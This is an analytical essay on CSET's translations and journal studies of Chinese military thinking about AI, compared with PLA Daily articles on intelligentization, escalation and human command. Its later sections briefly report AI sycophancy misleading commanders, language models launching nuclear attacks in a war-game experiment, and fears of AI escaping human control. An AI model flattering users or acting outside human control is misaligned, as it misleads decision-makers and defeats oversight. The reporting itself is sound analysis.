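# CSET's translations and analyses of Chinese military writing on AI, and how they compare with PLA Daily

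## What CSET translates, and the kinds of Chinese military writing on AI

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research center at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. that studies the effects of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), advanced computing and biotechnology. It was founded in January 2019 and is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, according to *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy. Much of its work concerns China, and it publishes English translations of Chinese documents alongside its own research.

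Some of that research is about what people in and around the Chinese military think about AI. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Chinese Communist Party and publishes little about how it would fight with AI, but PLA officers, defense industry engineers and academics publish a good deal. Two CSET studies, by Ryan Fedasiuk in 2020 and Sam Bresnick in 2024, survey what these experts write in Chinese journals. Neither study is based on PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, so their findings may not apply to it.

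### CSET's translations

CSET has its own translation team, managed by Ben Murphy. He joined after 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, where his jobs included linguist, analyst and editor, according to his CSET staff page. He also does some of CSET's analysis, and co-wrote *Harnessed Lightning* with two others.

Many of the texts the team translates are government documents, such as the outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2021 to 2025. CSET has also translated a list of emerging technologies of interest to the military, issued by the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, which regulates the defense industry. It has translated a local government's plan for military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies, and called it one of the most detailed such plans. CSET also translated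 a 2018 article on military-civil fusion in which a state think tank held up the United States as a model because, it argued, American law already joins the military and civilian industrial bases.

The team also translates newspaper articles. In 2018 the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* ran a series on 35 technologies that China had to import, and CSET published it in English in May 2022 under the title *Chokepoints*.

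Short posts called Translation Snapshots help readers find their way around the catalog. Each one groups translations on a single theme, summarizes each document, and links to the full text. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) covers five documents and gives the dates each appeared in Chinese and in English. CSET translated one technical document on generative AI five weeks after it came out, but took fifteen months to translate a set of guidelines for AI standards. An earlier Snapshot, CSET's *Chinese AI White Papers* (2023), covers seven reports by Chinese think tanks, including one on "trustworthy" AI from the research arm of the retailer JD and a think tank under the industry ministry. Readers who cannot find a document in the catalog can ask CSET to translate it.

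Most of these texts are by civilian ministries, planners and think tanks, so few are military writing in the strict sense. They are relevant to the PLA because it draws on the same companies and laboratories.

### Mechanization, informatization and intelligentization

The 14th Five-Year Plan directed the armed forces to "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization," in the CSET translation that *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) quotes. These three words are the PLA's standard terms for its modernization.

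Mechanization (机械化) means equipping the force with modern machinery such as ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) means connecting that machinery through networks and data links, so that one unit can use what another has detected. Intelligentization (智能化) means using AI and related technologies to analyze the data, speed up decisions and direct more precise operations. For example, equipping a destroyer with modern engines and guns is mechanization. Adding a data link that passes it a satellite's sighting of an enemy ship is informatization, and using software to pick out that ship from thousands of images is intelligentization. The stages overlap, and the PLA is still working on informatization. Stokes (2024) writes in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that Beijing regards the sequence as necessary to keep up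 with changes in the technology of war.

Xi Jinping, who leads the party and chairs its Central Military Commission, gave intelligentization its political weight. In his report to the 19th Party Congress in October 2017, he told the PLA to complete basic mechanization by 2020 and to speed up military intelligentization. He used the word three times at the next congress, in October 2022, according to *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025). Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, wrongly writes that the 2017 congress did not mention the concept. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021) quotes the 2017 report on intelligentization and begins its sample of articles on the day Xi delivered the report.

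The term has no public official definition. Bassler and Noon wrote in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021) that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan. Nearly three years later, Bresnick found that the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and judged the vagueness deliberate. Most of the Chinese authors in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample never define "intelligent warfare" and instead describe it, for example as a new stage of war based on AI and autonomy. They tend to use that phrase for the fighting itself and "military intelligentization" for any military use of AI, but they often conflate the two. Two authors who both welcome intelligentization may therefore mean different things by it, and neither can claim to be stating doctrine.

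### PLA Daily

PLA Daily (解放军报, *Jiefangjun Bao*) first appeared on January 1, 1956. It is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, and is published by the commission's Political Work Department, according to East View's *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily) Digital Archive*. Its readers are mainly serving members of the PLA and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, though it has been available to the public since 1987. Editors check that its contents agree with military and party positions, according to an independent translator's introduction to Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a PLA Daily article about artificial general intelligence.

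Besides news and official announcements, PLA Daily carries military theory. Takagi reports that it typically prints four theory articles every Tuesday and Thursday, and counted about 370 in 2023. Rong and Hu's article, for example, ran on a Tuesday, on page 7, in a section called Military Forum, under a standing banner with Xi's instruction to study military affairs, war and fighting. It belonged to a column on intelligentized warfare that had reached more than 70 installments by April 2023. Rong and Hu both teach at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

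Takagi calls PLA Daily authoritative. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who took three quarters of their 52 articles from PLA Daily and another military newspaper, caution that the ideas in them may not represent official policy. These judgments are compatible because an unsigned announcement in PLA Daily states the institution's position, while a signed theory article gives its authors' views, which the editors considered fit to print for the troops. Editors limit what authors can say, but authors can still disagree within those limits.

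No PLA Daily article on military AI appears in CSET's two Snapshots on AI, on Murphy's staff page, or in the other CSET translation notices consulted for this report. CSET's full catalog is longer and may contain one.

### Four kinds of source

Anyone who writes about Chinese military AI from public documents is using some mix of four kinds of text.

| Kind of source | Who writes it | For whom |
|---|---|---|
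| Official plans and white papers | Government and party bodies | Ministries, provinces and the military, with foreign governments looking on |
| PLA Daily articles | Officers and military academics, under editorial review | Serving troops |
| Journal articles | PLA officers and researchers, defense engineers, academics | Other Chinese defense experts |
| Procurement notices | Military bodies that want to buy something | Chinese companies, especially those new to military work |

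Official plans carry the most authority but give the least detail. They are good evidence of what the leadership wants others to pursue, but poor evidence of what anyone has built. Fedasiuk, in CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), notes that skeptics can dismiss them as "cheap talk." They can also mislead by omission. Martinson (2026), in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, traces how the term "military-civil fusion" vanished from public documents after American officials began to attack the policy. The 13th Five-Year Plan outline had a subsection on it. The 14th, which CSET translated, did not mention it, and neither did the 15th, which came out in March 2026. Yet the party's charter still listed fusion among its strategies after the 2022 revision, and the provincial commissions in charge of it kept working. Guangdong province disclosed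 in an appendix to its own plan that it meant to write a separate fusion plan, which it never published. Martinson concludes that analysts rely too heavily on authoritative documents. At the least, a topic's absence from one of them, however well translated, is weak evidence that the policy has ended.

Newspaper articles show what the military is willing to tell its own people. If PLA Daily prints a warning about AI, that warning is permissible inside the PLA, but commanders don't necessarily share it. Someone who writes an optimistic article may still have doubts, since the page exists partly to encourage the troops to take up what Xi has asked for.

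Journals come closer to a professional conversation. Bresnick argues that their contributors have little reason to mislead, because they write for other Chinese specialists. It is plausible that they don't deliberately deceive, but they may still hold back, since open criticism of the PLA can hurt a career and censors can remove whole publications. Many also work outside the PLA and may know little about its secret programs, and the insiders who do know are unlikely to be free to write about them. Bresnick therefore does not claim that these writers influence the PLA. The journals can show which problems Chinese specialists consider real and worth discussing, but not whether the PLA has already solved them or whether its commanders pay attention to what the specialists write.

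Procurement notices are the most concrete of the four. In a request for proposal, a military body describes something it wants to buy and invites bids, often in surprising detail, because companies new to military work need to know what to build. CSET has collected thousands of them. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) note in *China’s Military AI Wish List* that their collection leaves out classified purchases and that they identified no requests for major weapons systems in it. Many of the sums are small enough to suggest experiments. The notices have also gone offline, and the study omits citations to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other researchers cannot easily check its interpretations. A request shows only what the military wants, and the product may arrive late, work badly or never exist. Contract award notices, which CSET used in *Pulling Back the Curtain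 on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, also show that the buyer chose a supplier.

### How word choice changes the meaning

English readers depend on the translator's decisions, whatever the source. In an endnote, Bresnick describes two that matter a great deal for military AI.

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security." A drone misreading a scene and firing on its own side is a safety failure, while an enemy tampering with the drone's training data is a security failure. A Chinese author who writes that military AI has 安全 problems could mean either or both, and an English version that says "security" throughout would make the author sound worried about hackers but not accidents. Bresnick chose between the two words by context. CSET's Snapshots sometimes keep both. The title of one white paper has only "security," but the summary beneath it describes "security and safety standards."

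CSET always translates 可解释性 as "explainability," though the term can also mean "interpretability" and Bresnick calls that translation acceptable. Many English-speaking researchers use "interpretability" for how far a person can follow a model's inner workings and "explainability" for the account one can give of a particular output, although usage varies. The Chinese term does not require that distinction, so when CSET reports that Chinese experts worry about explainability, the experts may not have the narrower English sense in mind.

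A third case is 通用人工智能, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence," a machine on a par with humans, or "general-purpose AI." The translator of Rong and Hu's article argues that a 2025 analysis overstated Beijing's interest in human-level AI by reading the phrase in the first sense. Rong and Hu more clearly mean the first sense, because they spell the term out once and then switch to the English letters "AGI."

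Official English versions do not solve the problem. Martinson points out that China's 2019 defense white paper refers to military-civil fusion in Chinese, but the government's translation says "aligning civil and military endeavors." China Focus' *What’s Lost in Translation?* compares 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents with their official English texts and reports critical differences, along with many minor ones. This is a good reason to have independent translators, and to print the Chinese beside the English where a point depends on one word.

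### Other translators

CSET is one of several American institutions doing this work, and some of the others are part of the US military. The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College translates *People's Navy*, the newspaper of the PLA Navy. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024) opened a numbered series from the institute in April 2024. It comes from a run of articles meant to teach naval personnel about intelligent warfare. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute has a translation series called *In Their Own Words*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published translated speeches, articles and policy documents through *Interpret: China* since February 2022.

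Each of these projects also decides what to leave untranslated. CSIS says it weighs an author's affiliations, how widely others cite a document and whether it gives the official line or a new argument. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a study of 335 texts from that archive, argues that such choices shape the picture of China more than any systematic departure from the Chinese wording. The same caution applies to CSET, whose translations lean toward plans, standards and white papers. Someone who read only those would learn a lot about what the Chinese state wants from AI and much less about what its officers think of it. CSET tries to fill that gap with its studies of the journals.

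## CSET's case that Chinese experts see both promise and danger in military AI

Ryan Fedasiuk and Sam Bresnick each read dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. Both found authors who expect AI to transform war but also fear that it will fail in combat or start a war nobody wanted.

### Why they read journals

One objection to official plans is that they are "cheap talk", a game theory term for a message that requires no sacrifice or commitment from the sender. A listener has little reason to believe such a message when the sender gains from being believed. Beijing, for example, can announce that it will lead the world in a technology whether or not anyone is building it. Fedasiuk took the objection seriously and supplemented the plans with articles by people who work on the technology.

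He refers readers to The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, a 2019 essay by Joel Wuthnow, on what public sources can reveal. Wuthnow notes that official texts are often vague. The party wants "world-class forces" by mid-century, for example, but has not explained whether that means modern equipment, the ability to beat the United States in a regional war, or a global presence. Official statements can also be false. Xi Jinping pledged in 2015 that China would not militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but satellite images soon showed that it was doing so.

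Wuthnow is also cautious about expert writing. There is plenty of it, but outsiders don't know how closely it resembles thinking inside the party, and they struggle to tell well-informed experts from those who are "merely prolific." Relying on journals therefore resolves only part of the cheap-talk objection, since a sincere author may still not know what the leadership thinks.

### Fedasiuk's 2020 brief

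Fedasiuk studied 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense industry engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities. He sorts their arguments by how AI affects military capabilities and strategic stability. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to fear that it could not strike back. The same application can help one of these and harm the other. For example, software that finds missile launchers in satellite images improves its owner's targeting but gives the other side reason to fear a first strike.

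The authors were mostly optimistic about AI's capabilities. They expected machine learning to make militaries better at detecting, tracking and striking targets, chiefly through intelligent munitions, drones, and software for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. They also thought it would lower the cost of deploying force or of signaling with it. A drone patrol near a disputed island, for instance, can show resolve without risking a pilot. Their main technical worry was adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning model err. A pattern painted on a truck might lead image recognition software to classify the truck as a bus. They also feared that cyber vulnerabilities could threaten command and control.

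The Chinese experts were pessimistic about stability, both in general and between China and the United States. They argued most often that AI could raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and could weaken a country's ability to retaliate. They feared that American AI would overwhelm Chinese air defenses, expose command systems to attack, or leave China less time to respond to an imminent strike. Fedasiuk traced these fears mainly to a few American technologies: the long-range AGM-158C anti-ship missile, automated tools for finding and exploiting software flaws, and software that supports commanders' decisions or trains them. The concern about retaliation matters most because a state deters a nuclear attack by being able to answer one. Leaders who doubt that their weapons would survive an attack have a reason to use them early in a crisis.

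Fedasiuk also concluded that Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they cite outdated or inaccurate projections of US investment and forces. He compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was in fact ahead, whereas Fedasiuk does not suggest that China was ahead in AI, so the comparison applies only to the exaggerated fear of a rival. He measured Chinese estimates against open-source reporting, which may understate secret American programs.

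Chinese experts wrote frankly about problems at home. Engineers lacked data and computing power, and the high-end chips that large neural networks need were scarce. Many service members lacked the technical literacy to use what the engineers built, and too few people had the necessary security clearances. The experts also worried about Chinese advances leaking abroad, and Fedasiuk notes that Chinese engineers had taken steps to keep technology from reaching the United States.

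He drew three recommendations from this. The United States should preserve its lead by restricting the PLA's access to data, skilled people and advanced semiconductors. It should avoid an arms race and weigh the drawbacks before building systems such as one that autonomously tracks China's road-mobile missile launchers. It should also reduce the risk of escalation through confidence-building measures and negotiations, keeping talks on autonomous weapons separate from talks on China's nuclear arsenal.

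The first two of these are in tension. Fedasiuk reports that Chinese experts frequently cite the gap with the United States to justify faster research and more investment, so keeping the gap wide also gives them that argument. He concedes that it is unclear whether China would reciprocate American restraint. Washington did impose export controls on advanced semiconductors in October 2022, two years after the brief came out.

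### Bresnick's 2024 report

Bresnick explained on the podcast *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024) that he began with two claims he kept hearing from Americans. They said that China was catching up with the United States in military AI or even pulling ahead, and that it cared less about the risks and would cut corners on testing. When he asked people why they believed this, their answers did not satisfy him. As evidence of Chinese progress, they often cited only China's heavy spending.

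He searched the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a database of millions of Chinese papers, for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts contained certain pairs of terms, such as "weapon" and "artificial intelligence." Of the roughly 250 papers he found, he read the 130 that were relevant to military AI, paying closest attention to the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding it.

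PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59 articles, authors at defense companies and research institutes wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 are a mixture, including eight with no affiliation given. More than three quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies. Bresnick logged the problems the authors described and the remedies they proposed in each article. Because open criticism of the PLA can be risky, he also treated a recommendation to develop something as evidence that the PLA needed to make progress on it. This is a reasonable way to read cautious writers, but it will sometimes result in routine advice being read as an admission of weakness.

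Bresnick calls the hopes in these articles exuberant, and they resemble those that Fedasiuk found. The writers expect swarms of drones, better reconnaissance, faster decisions and far fewer humans on the battlefield. Many see a chance to "overtake on the curve," a Chinese phrase for passing a rival at a bend in the road. Yet most think the United States is ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that Chinese military AI was still in its infancy, which Bresnick suspects is an overstatement. He told McBrien and colleagues that China and the United States each worry about the other's lead.

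#### Doubts about trust

Bresnick sorted the authors' doubts about the technology itself under six headings that American officials would recognize.

| Heading | What it means | An example from Bresnick's report |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | People can tell why a system produced an output | Algorithms that nobody can explain would be dangerous in nuclear command or early warning |
| Controllability | People can direct the system and stop it | Humans may not be able to control AI completely, which could endanger society |
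| Reliability | The system works consistently | Unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely |
| Robustness and security | The system withstands attack and changed conditions | Adversarial examples can fool neural networks trained on particular datasets |
| Predictability | People can anticipate what the system will do | Unpredictable systems will cause more accidents and mistakes |
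| Bias | The system's errors are not skewed in a harmful way | Image recognition algorithms are prone to bias |

The table lists 20 concerns, eight under explainability and only one under bias. Bresnick presents them as examples, and his notes cite 18 articles for them. One of those articles, by Zeng Zilin on the US Army's adoption of AI, is the source for five of the 20. Both concerns about controllability come from articles about law. The table is good evidence that Chinese authors know the whole vocabulary of trustworthy AI, but weaker evidence that engineers working on Chinese weapons share every concern in it.

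#### Data, standards and testing

The problems with data are more specific to the PLA. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data is kept on paper and seldom digitized, so it contains errors and other units cannot train their systems on it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of battle, and a model trained on them may behave differently in combat. Simulations take time and money. Some authors argue that even a war would not fully solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label battlefield data correctly. If a system recorded a strike on a decoy as a strike on a launcher, the next model would be trained on a false record.

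The authors suggest several ways around the data shortage. The military could collect its data more carefully, or pay commercial firms to process it. Engineers could use methods that need fewer examples, such as transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on one problem to a similar one. They could also combine the data with human knowledge in a form that machines can use.

The Chinese experts Bresnick cites also find fault with much of the equipment that AI depends on. They describe Chinese sensors as below the best international quality, data links as too slow for large amounts of drone video, and long-range communication with underwater vehicles as difficult or impossible.

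Chinese experts also complain that different organizations build intelligent equipment without shared standards for data, software or interfaces. One article describes development in "scattered and chaotic conditions." This matters because the PLA wants to fight with networks of sensors, command posts and weapons, and a drone from one manufacturer is of limited use if it can't send target data to a missile from another.

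Testing is hard because nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet in war. Chinese authors add that tests are expensive and can be dangerous, and that the PLA lacks agreed standards for them. Some want manufacturers to test each component before it is connected to the rest, and to test the connected system as well, since a drone that flies well alone may still fail in a swarm.

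#### Does China care about AI risk?

Bresnick argues that many Chinese experts express misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in war. They worry about escalation, civilian deaths and strikes on their own forces. They also argue that soldiers who distrust a system will use it badly or not at all. As an example of the American view he disputes, Bresnick cites the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up.

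Some of the concern is about China's own freedom of action and does not depend on sharing American values about AI. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, writes that Chinese defense experts fear AI will make military crises harder for Beijing to control and to benefit from.

Bresnick's evidence refutes the claim that nobody in China's defense community cares about these risks, but not the narrower claim that the Chinese government will accept more risk in order to catch up. He told McBrien and colleagues that he found it believable that Chinese officials had not taken AI risk very seriously in talks with the United States, perhaps because they did not want to limit their own options. The experts don't ask the PLA to stop, and most appear to favor developing the weapons despite their concerns.

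Bresnick still recommended dialogue. He thought binding agreements on military AI would be difficult, but the United States and China could discuss limits on AI in nuclear command and control, testing standards, and confidence-building measures. He called their first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, a step in the right direction despite the tensions they revealed. He hoped U.S. officials could use the journals to show their Chinese counterparts that people in their own system had already raised these problems.

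### What changed between the two studies

CSET's translations and analyses have much in common with PLA Daily. In both, Chinese experts expect AI to improve targeting, believe the United States leads, fear for strategic stability, and complain about data and computing power. Both also mention adversarial examples.

Bresnick adds a detailed account of trust, standards and testing, and of problems with sensors and communications. He set out to find barriers, while Fedasiuk asked a broader question, so these additions don't show that Chinese experts discovered the problems after 2020. The shortage of technically literate personnel is prominent in Fedasiuk's findings and absent from Bresnick's only because Bresnick left workforce issues out of his analysis, though the articles he studied raise them too. Fedasiuk judged that his Chinese authors exaggerated the American lead, while Bresnick mostly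 reports that his authors believe in it and says it is unclear how far their perceptions match reality.

Bresnick's sample ends on December 31, 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, so neither study covers the military use of large language models. Some of the technical judgments are now outdated, such as several authors' view that AI could handle only narrow, well-defined tasks and struggled with abstract concepts and reasoning. The PLA's lack of combat data is a more lasting problem, because better models do not give it combat experience from which to collect that data.

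### How much the samples can prove

Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discuss barriers, so they cannot show how common doubt is among Chinese experts. The closest available figure is 59 of 130, or 45 percent, but that is the share of authors who discussed some obstacle, such as a slow data link, not the share who distrust AI. Bresnick does not give this figure or list the problem among his caveats. The problem follows from how he built the sample, as do the next two points.

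His search terms favored writing about risk. Of the seven English pairs in his appendix, six combine AI or machine learning with "deterrence," "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability," and only one uses the general word "weapon." An author who puts "strategic stability" in an abstract about AI is probably going to argue that AI threatens it. An author who writes about AI in supply depots may use none of these words, and the search would miss the article. This weakens Bresnick's finding that most of the authors he cites think emerging technologies could harm strategic stability. It has much less bearing on the paper records in Dalian. (The Chinese column of the appendix repeats the word for "deterrence" where the English has "nuclear weapons," apparently by mistake. The search for "weapon," 武器, should have caught most of those articles anyway, because the Chinese for "nuclear weapon," 核武器,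 contains it.)

Some authors also had reasons to stress weakness. The complaint about Chinese sensors comes from the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, who also asks the state to fund companies in his field. He may well be right about the sensors, but he has an interest in saying so. Other worries may come from American writing. One reviewer of Bresnick's report noted that Chinese defense analysts rarely discuss how a cyberattack could escalate to physical combat, and Bresnick acknowledges that an author who did so may have been repeating an American idea.

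Bresnick's own caveats about censorship and his authors' limited access and unknown influence also apply. He told McBrien and colleagues that journals are potentially less censored than the mass media, because academics use them to talk to each other, but that nobody can know how much censorship or self-censorship affected the sample. The database may also miss newer or more specialized journals. Censorship probably hides some doubt, while his selection of articles makes doubt look more common than it is, and there is no way to calculate which effect is larger.

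A later study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organization, provides a partial check on CSET's account. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, they reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated journals. PLA authors still complained of scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI. They also warned about software backdoors and "information cocoons," which the researchers list as a new source of bad decisions. CSET's account of the practical obstacles therefore holds up well several years later, in a sample CSET did not choose.

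Bresnick's account of the fear of escalation is less well supported. Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. Opinion may have shifted after 2022, or Bresnick's search terms may have made the worry look more common than it was. The choice of journals probably matters too. Several of the articles that Bresnick cites on stability appeared in foreign policy and international security journals, such as *Foreign Affairs Review* and *Global Review*, which a sample of PLA-affiliated journals would probably leave out. PLA-affiliated authors wrote at least one of these articles, so the concern does exist inside the military, but they may raise it mainly with diplomats and scholars.

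## Whether PLA Daily says the same as the journals

Most of what Fedasiuk and Bresnick found in Chinese journals also appears in PLA Daily. Its writers expect AI to speed up command and fill the battlefield with drones, and they warn that it could escape control or start a war by accident. They write less than the journals do about specific faults in the PLA's equipment. They also repeatedly say that a human commander must make the final decision, a point that is less prominent in CSET's account.

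### Who read which texts

CSET's two studies are based on journals, so comparing the journals with PLA Daily depends on other researchers' work. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, of the American research organization CNA, and Takagi read mainly or only newspapers, while Wang and colleagues at RAND used both newspapers and journals. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) counted keywords across more than eight years of PLA Daily.

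| Study | Period | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | October 2017 to December 2020 | 52 articles from six outlets, 69 percent of them from PLA Daily |
| Takagi | 2023 | All of PLA Daily's military theory articles, about 370 |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2024 to July 2025 | 16 journals, plus keyword searches of PLA Daily, state television and other news media |
| Lim | January 2018 to June 2026 | Keyword counts over more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles |

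Nearly a third of Pollpeter and Kerrigan's articles come from outside PLA Daily, which affects some of their findings. For example, they report that cheap robots could make war more likely by lowering its cost. Their sources for this are an article in a social science newspaper and another in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School.

The RAND study is the hardest to use. Its preface describes a sample of more than 100 journal articles, but its appendix shows that this figure includes news pieces. Many of the journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, cover engineering, and for some articles the researchers could read only an abstract. An engineer summarizing a method for planning missile trajectories has no reason to bring up nuclear escalation. The study's finding that PLA authors pay little attention to escalation is therefore weaker evidence against Bresnick than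 it first appears. Wang and colleagues say they can't explain this finding, but suggest that PLA researchers may lack interest in the subject, discuss it only in classified journals, or leave it to civilians.

### PLA Daily's theory articles in 2023

Takagi published his study in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a US military journal, on January 27, 2025. Of the roughly 370 articles he read, 132 mentioned intelligentization or the military use of AI. Many of them expected AI to be effective in four areas:

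- Military decision-making (40 articles). AI could draft plans, predict how a battle will develop and point out risky choices to the commander.
- Unmanned weapons (27 articles). Drones and robots could fight in swarms, work without rest and operate in deep water or at high altitude.
- Cognitive domain operations (14 articles), which try to change what people believe and feel. Language models could analyze public opinion and write disinformation to suit the target.
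- Situational awareness (10 articles). AI could process more data from satellites and sensors than people can.

Some authors expected AI to take over command in stages. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar past battles. Later, the model would write reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans. In the last stage, AI would dominate decisions from planning through combat. PLA Daily writers cited AI's high scores on the US bar exam and a biology olympiad as a sign that it could surpass most commanders. These scores are weak evidence about command, because exams don't test how well someone handles an enemy who is trying to mislead them.

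Writers in the same pages warned of many dangers. Unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions, or malfunction because of biased training data. They also raise the risk of an unintended first strike. Military operations could move faster than political leaders can decide, so that a crisis escalates before anyone can stop it. Wars might become more frequent and break the laws of war. Writers also noted that reconnaissance produces unlabeled data that mixes true and false signals, which makes it poor training material.

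According to Takagi, they wanted to go ahead anyway because they expected AI to create new forms of war in which many current problems would no longer matter. PLA Daily's writers gave the example of the horse manure that once piled up in London's streets, a problem that went away when cars replaced horses. They also held that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them.

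Takagi concludes that the PLA is deeply aware of AI's dangers and knows that it may be overestimating the technology. His evidence supports the first claim better than the second. In the articles he describes, the writers admit that current AI has limits, but none of them says that the PLA's reforms rest on an overestimate. Some warn against the opposite mistake of playing down AI's potential because of what it can't yet do. Takagi counts the articles on each use of AI but not those on each risk, so his study can't show how common the warnings are.

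### Rong and Hu on artificial general intelligence

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" filled a page of PLA Daily on January 21, 2025. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as humans, would improve existing weapons and also speed up science and technology. Most of the article is about whether that would make war more or less likely.

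Rong and Hu begin with the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars result from mistaken estimates of each side's strength or will. If AGI makes such estimates more accurate, there should be fewer wars. They accept that AGI could prevent many miscalculations, but they give several reasons to doubt that wars would become rarer. Some wars have other causes. AGI is opaque and unpredictable, and nobody has used it in war, so it would add an "artificial intelligence fog". Good predictions could also make leaders overconfident and lead them to gamble.

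Rong and Hu's argument about first strikes starts from the belief that AGI would make attacking easier than defending, which would make striking first the best defense. Each side knows that the other can reason the same way, so both have cause to hurry in a crisis. CSET found a similar fear about strategic stability in the journals, although Rong and Hu apply it to a technology that did not yet exist.

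On deterrence, they ask whether a state could let AGI decide when to fire. If it refuses, AGI loses much of its power to frighten an enemy. If it agrees, machines with no stake in human life decide who dies. They cite an experiment in which language models playing a war game launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral starting position. (They credit Cornell University, which hosts the website where the paper appeared. The researchers worked at Stanford, Georgia Tech and other institutions.)

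Rong and Hu are least convincing on human control. They cite AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, and ask whether people could control a powerful AGI at all. Later they say that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values, but don't explain how. They end by telling readers to embrace AGI boldly, stay cautious and guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack.

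In an afterword, Ye Chaoyang switches from the letters "AGI" back to the Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 when he describes AI's progress from specialized systems to 通用 ones. The phrase is again ambiguous, since he could mean software that does many jobs or a machine that matches humans. The translator chose "general-purpose AI" for the afterword and "artificial general intelligence" for the article.

The translator, writing in 2026, also found no follow-up to the article. PLA writing on AI had turned to practical matters, such as using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, buying equipment, and connecting sensors to command systems. The article shows that PLA Daily will print serious doubts about controlling AGI, but not that the PLA is having a continuing debate about them.

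Two days after it carried Rong and Hu's article, the newspaper's column on intelligentized warfare published one with a very different tone by Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command. Wang and colleagues report that Gao and Chen described a system that would issue live target lists, assign weapons to the targets and autonomously close the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Gao and Chen presented automating the kill chain as a way to improve precision.

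### PLA Daily in 2026

Both tones continued in 2026. *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, Liu's article in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, describes a PLA Daily commentary on the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. According to the commentary, this was the first war in which AI played a part in the whole cycle of operations, from analyzing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessment. It called this a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, above all for finding and tracking the enemy and predicting its actions.

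In June, PLA Daily discussed sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper blamed how developers train models, including their use of human feedback. For example, if a commander already believes that the enemy will land in the north and asks a sycophantic model to assess the evidence, the model would emphasize signs of a northern landing and leave out other evidence. The commander would then take its answer as independent confirmation. PLA Daily warned that sycophancy could cause tactical and strategic miscalculations, losses and collateral damage, and called for steps to prevent it.

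PLA Daily published another such pair in the autumn. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), on the timing and momentum of military intelligentization, appeared online in October and opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes the way armies fight, often against their commanders' will. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), on uncertainty in command, followed in November. It acknowledges that AI has made the battlefield far more transparent, but argues that uncertainty remains in a less visible form at every link in the chain of command. This resembles Rong and Hu's "fog," now applied to AI that armies already use.

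PLA Daily usually responds to these dangers by saying that a human commander should have the last word over AI. One 2025 article argued that only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim counted 45 articles that took this position in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The number rose mostly because the newspaper's coverage of AI grew, from 967 articles to 2,513. As a share of that coverage, these articles rose only from about 5 percent to 6 percent.

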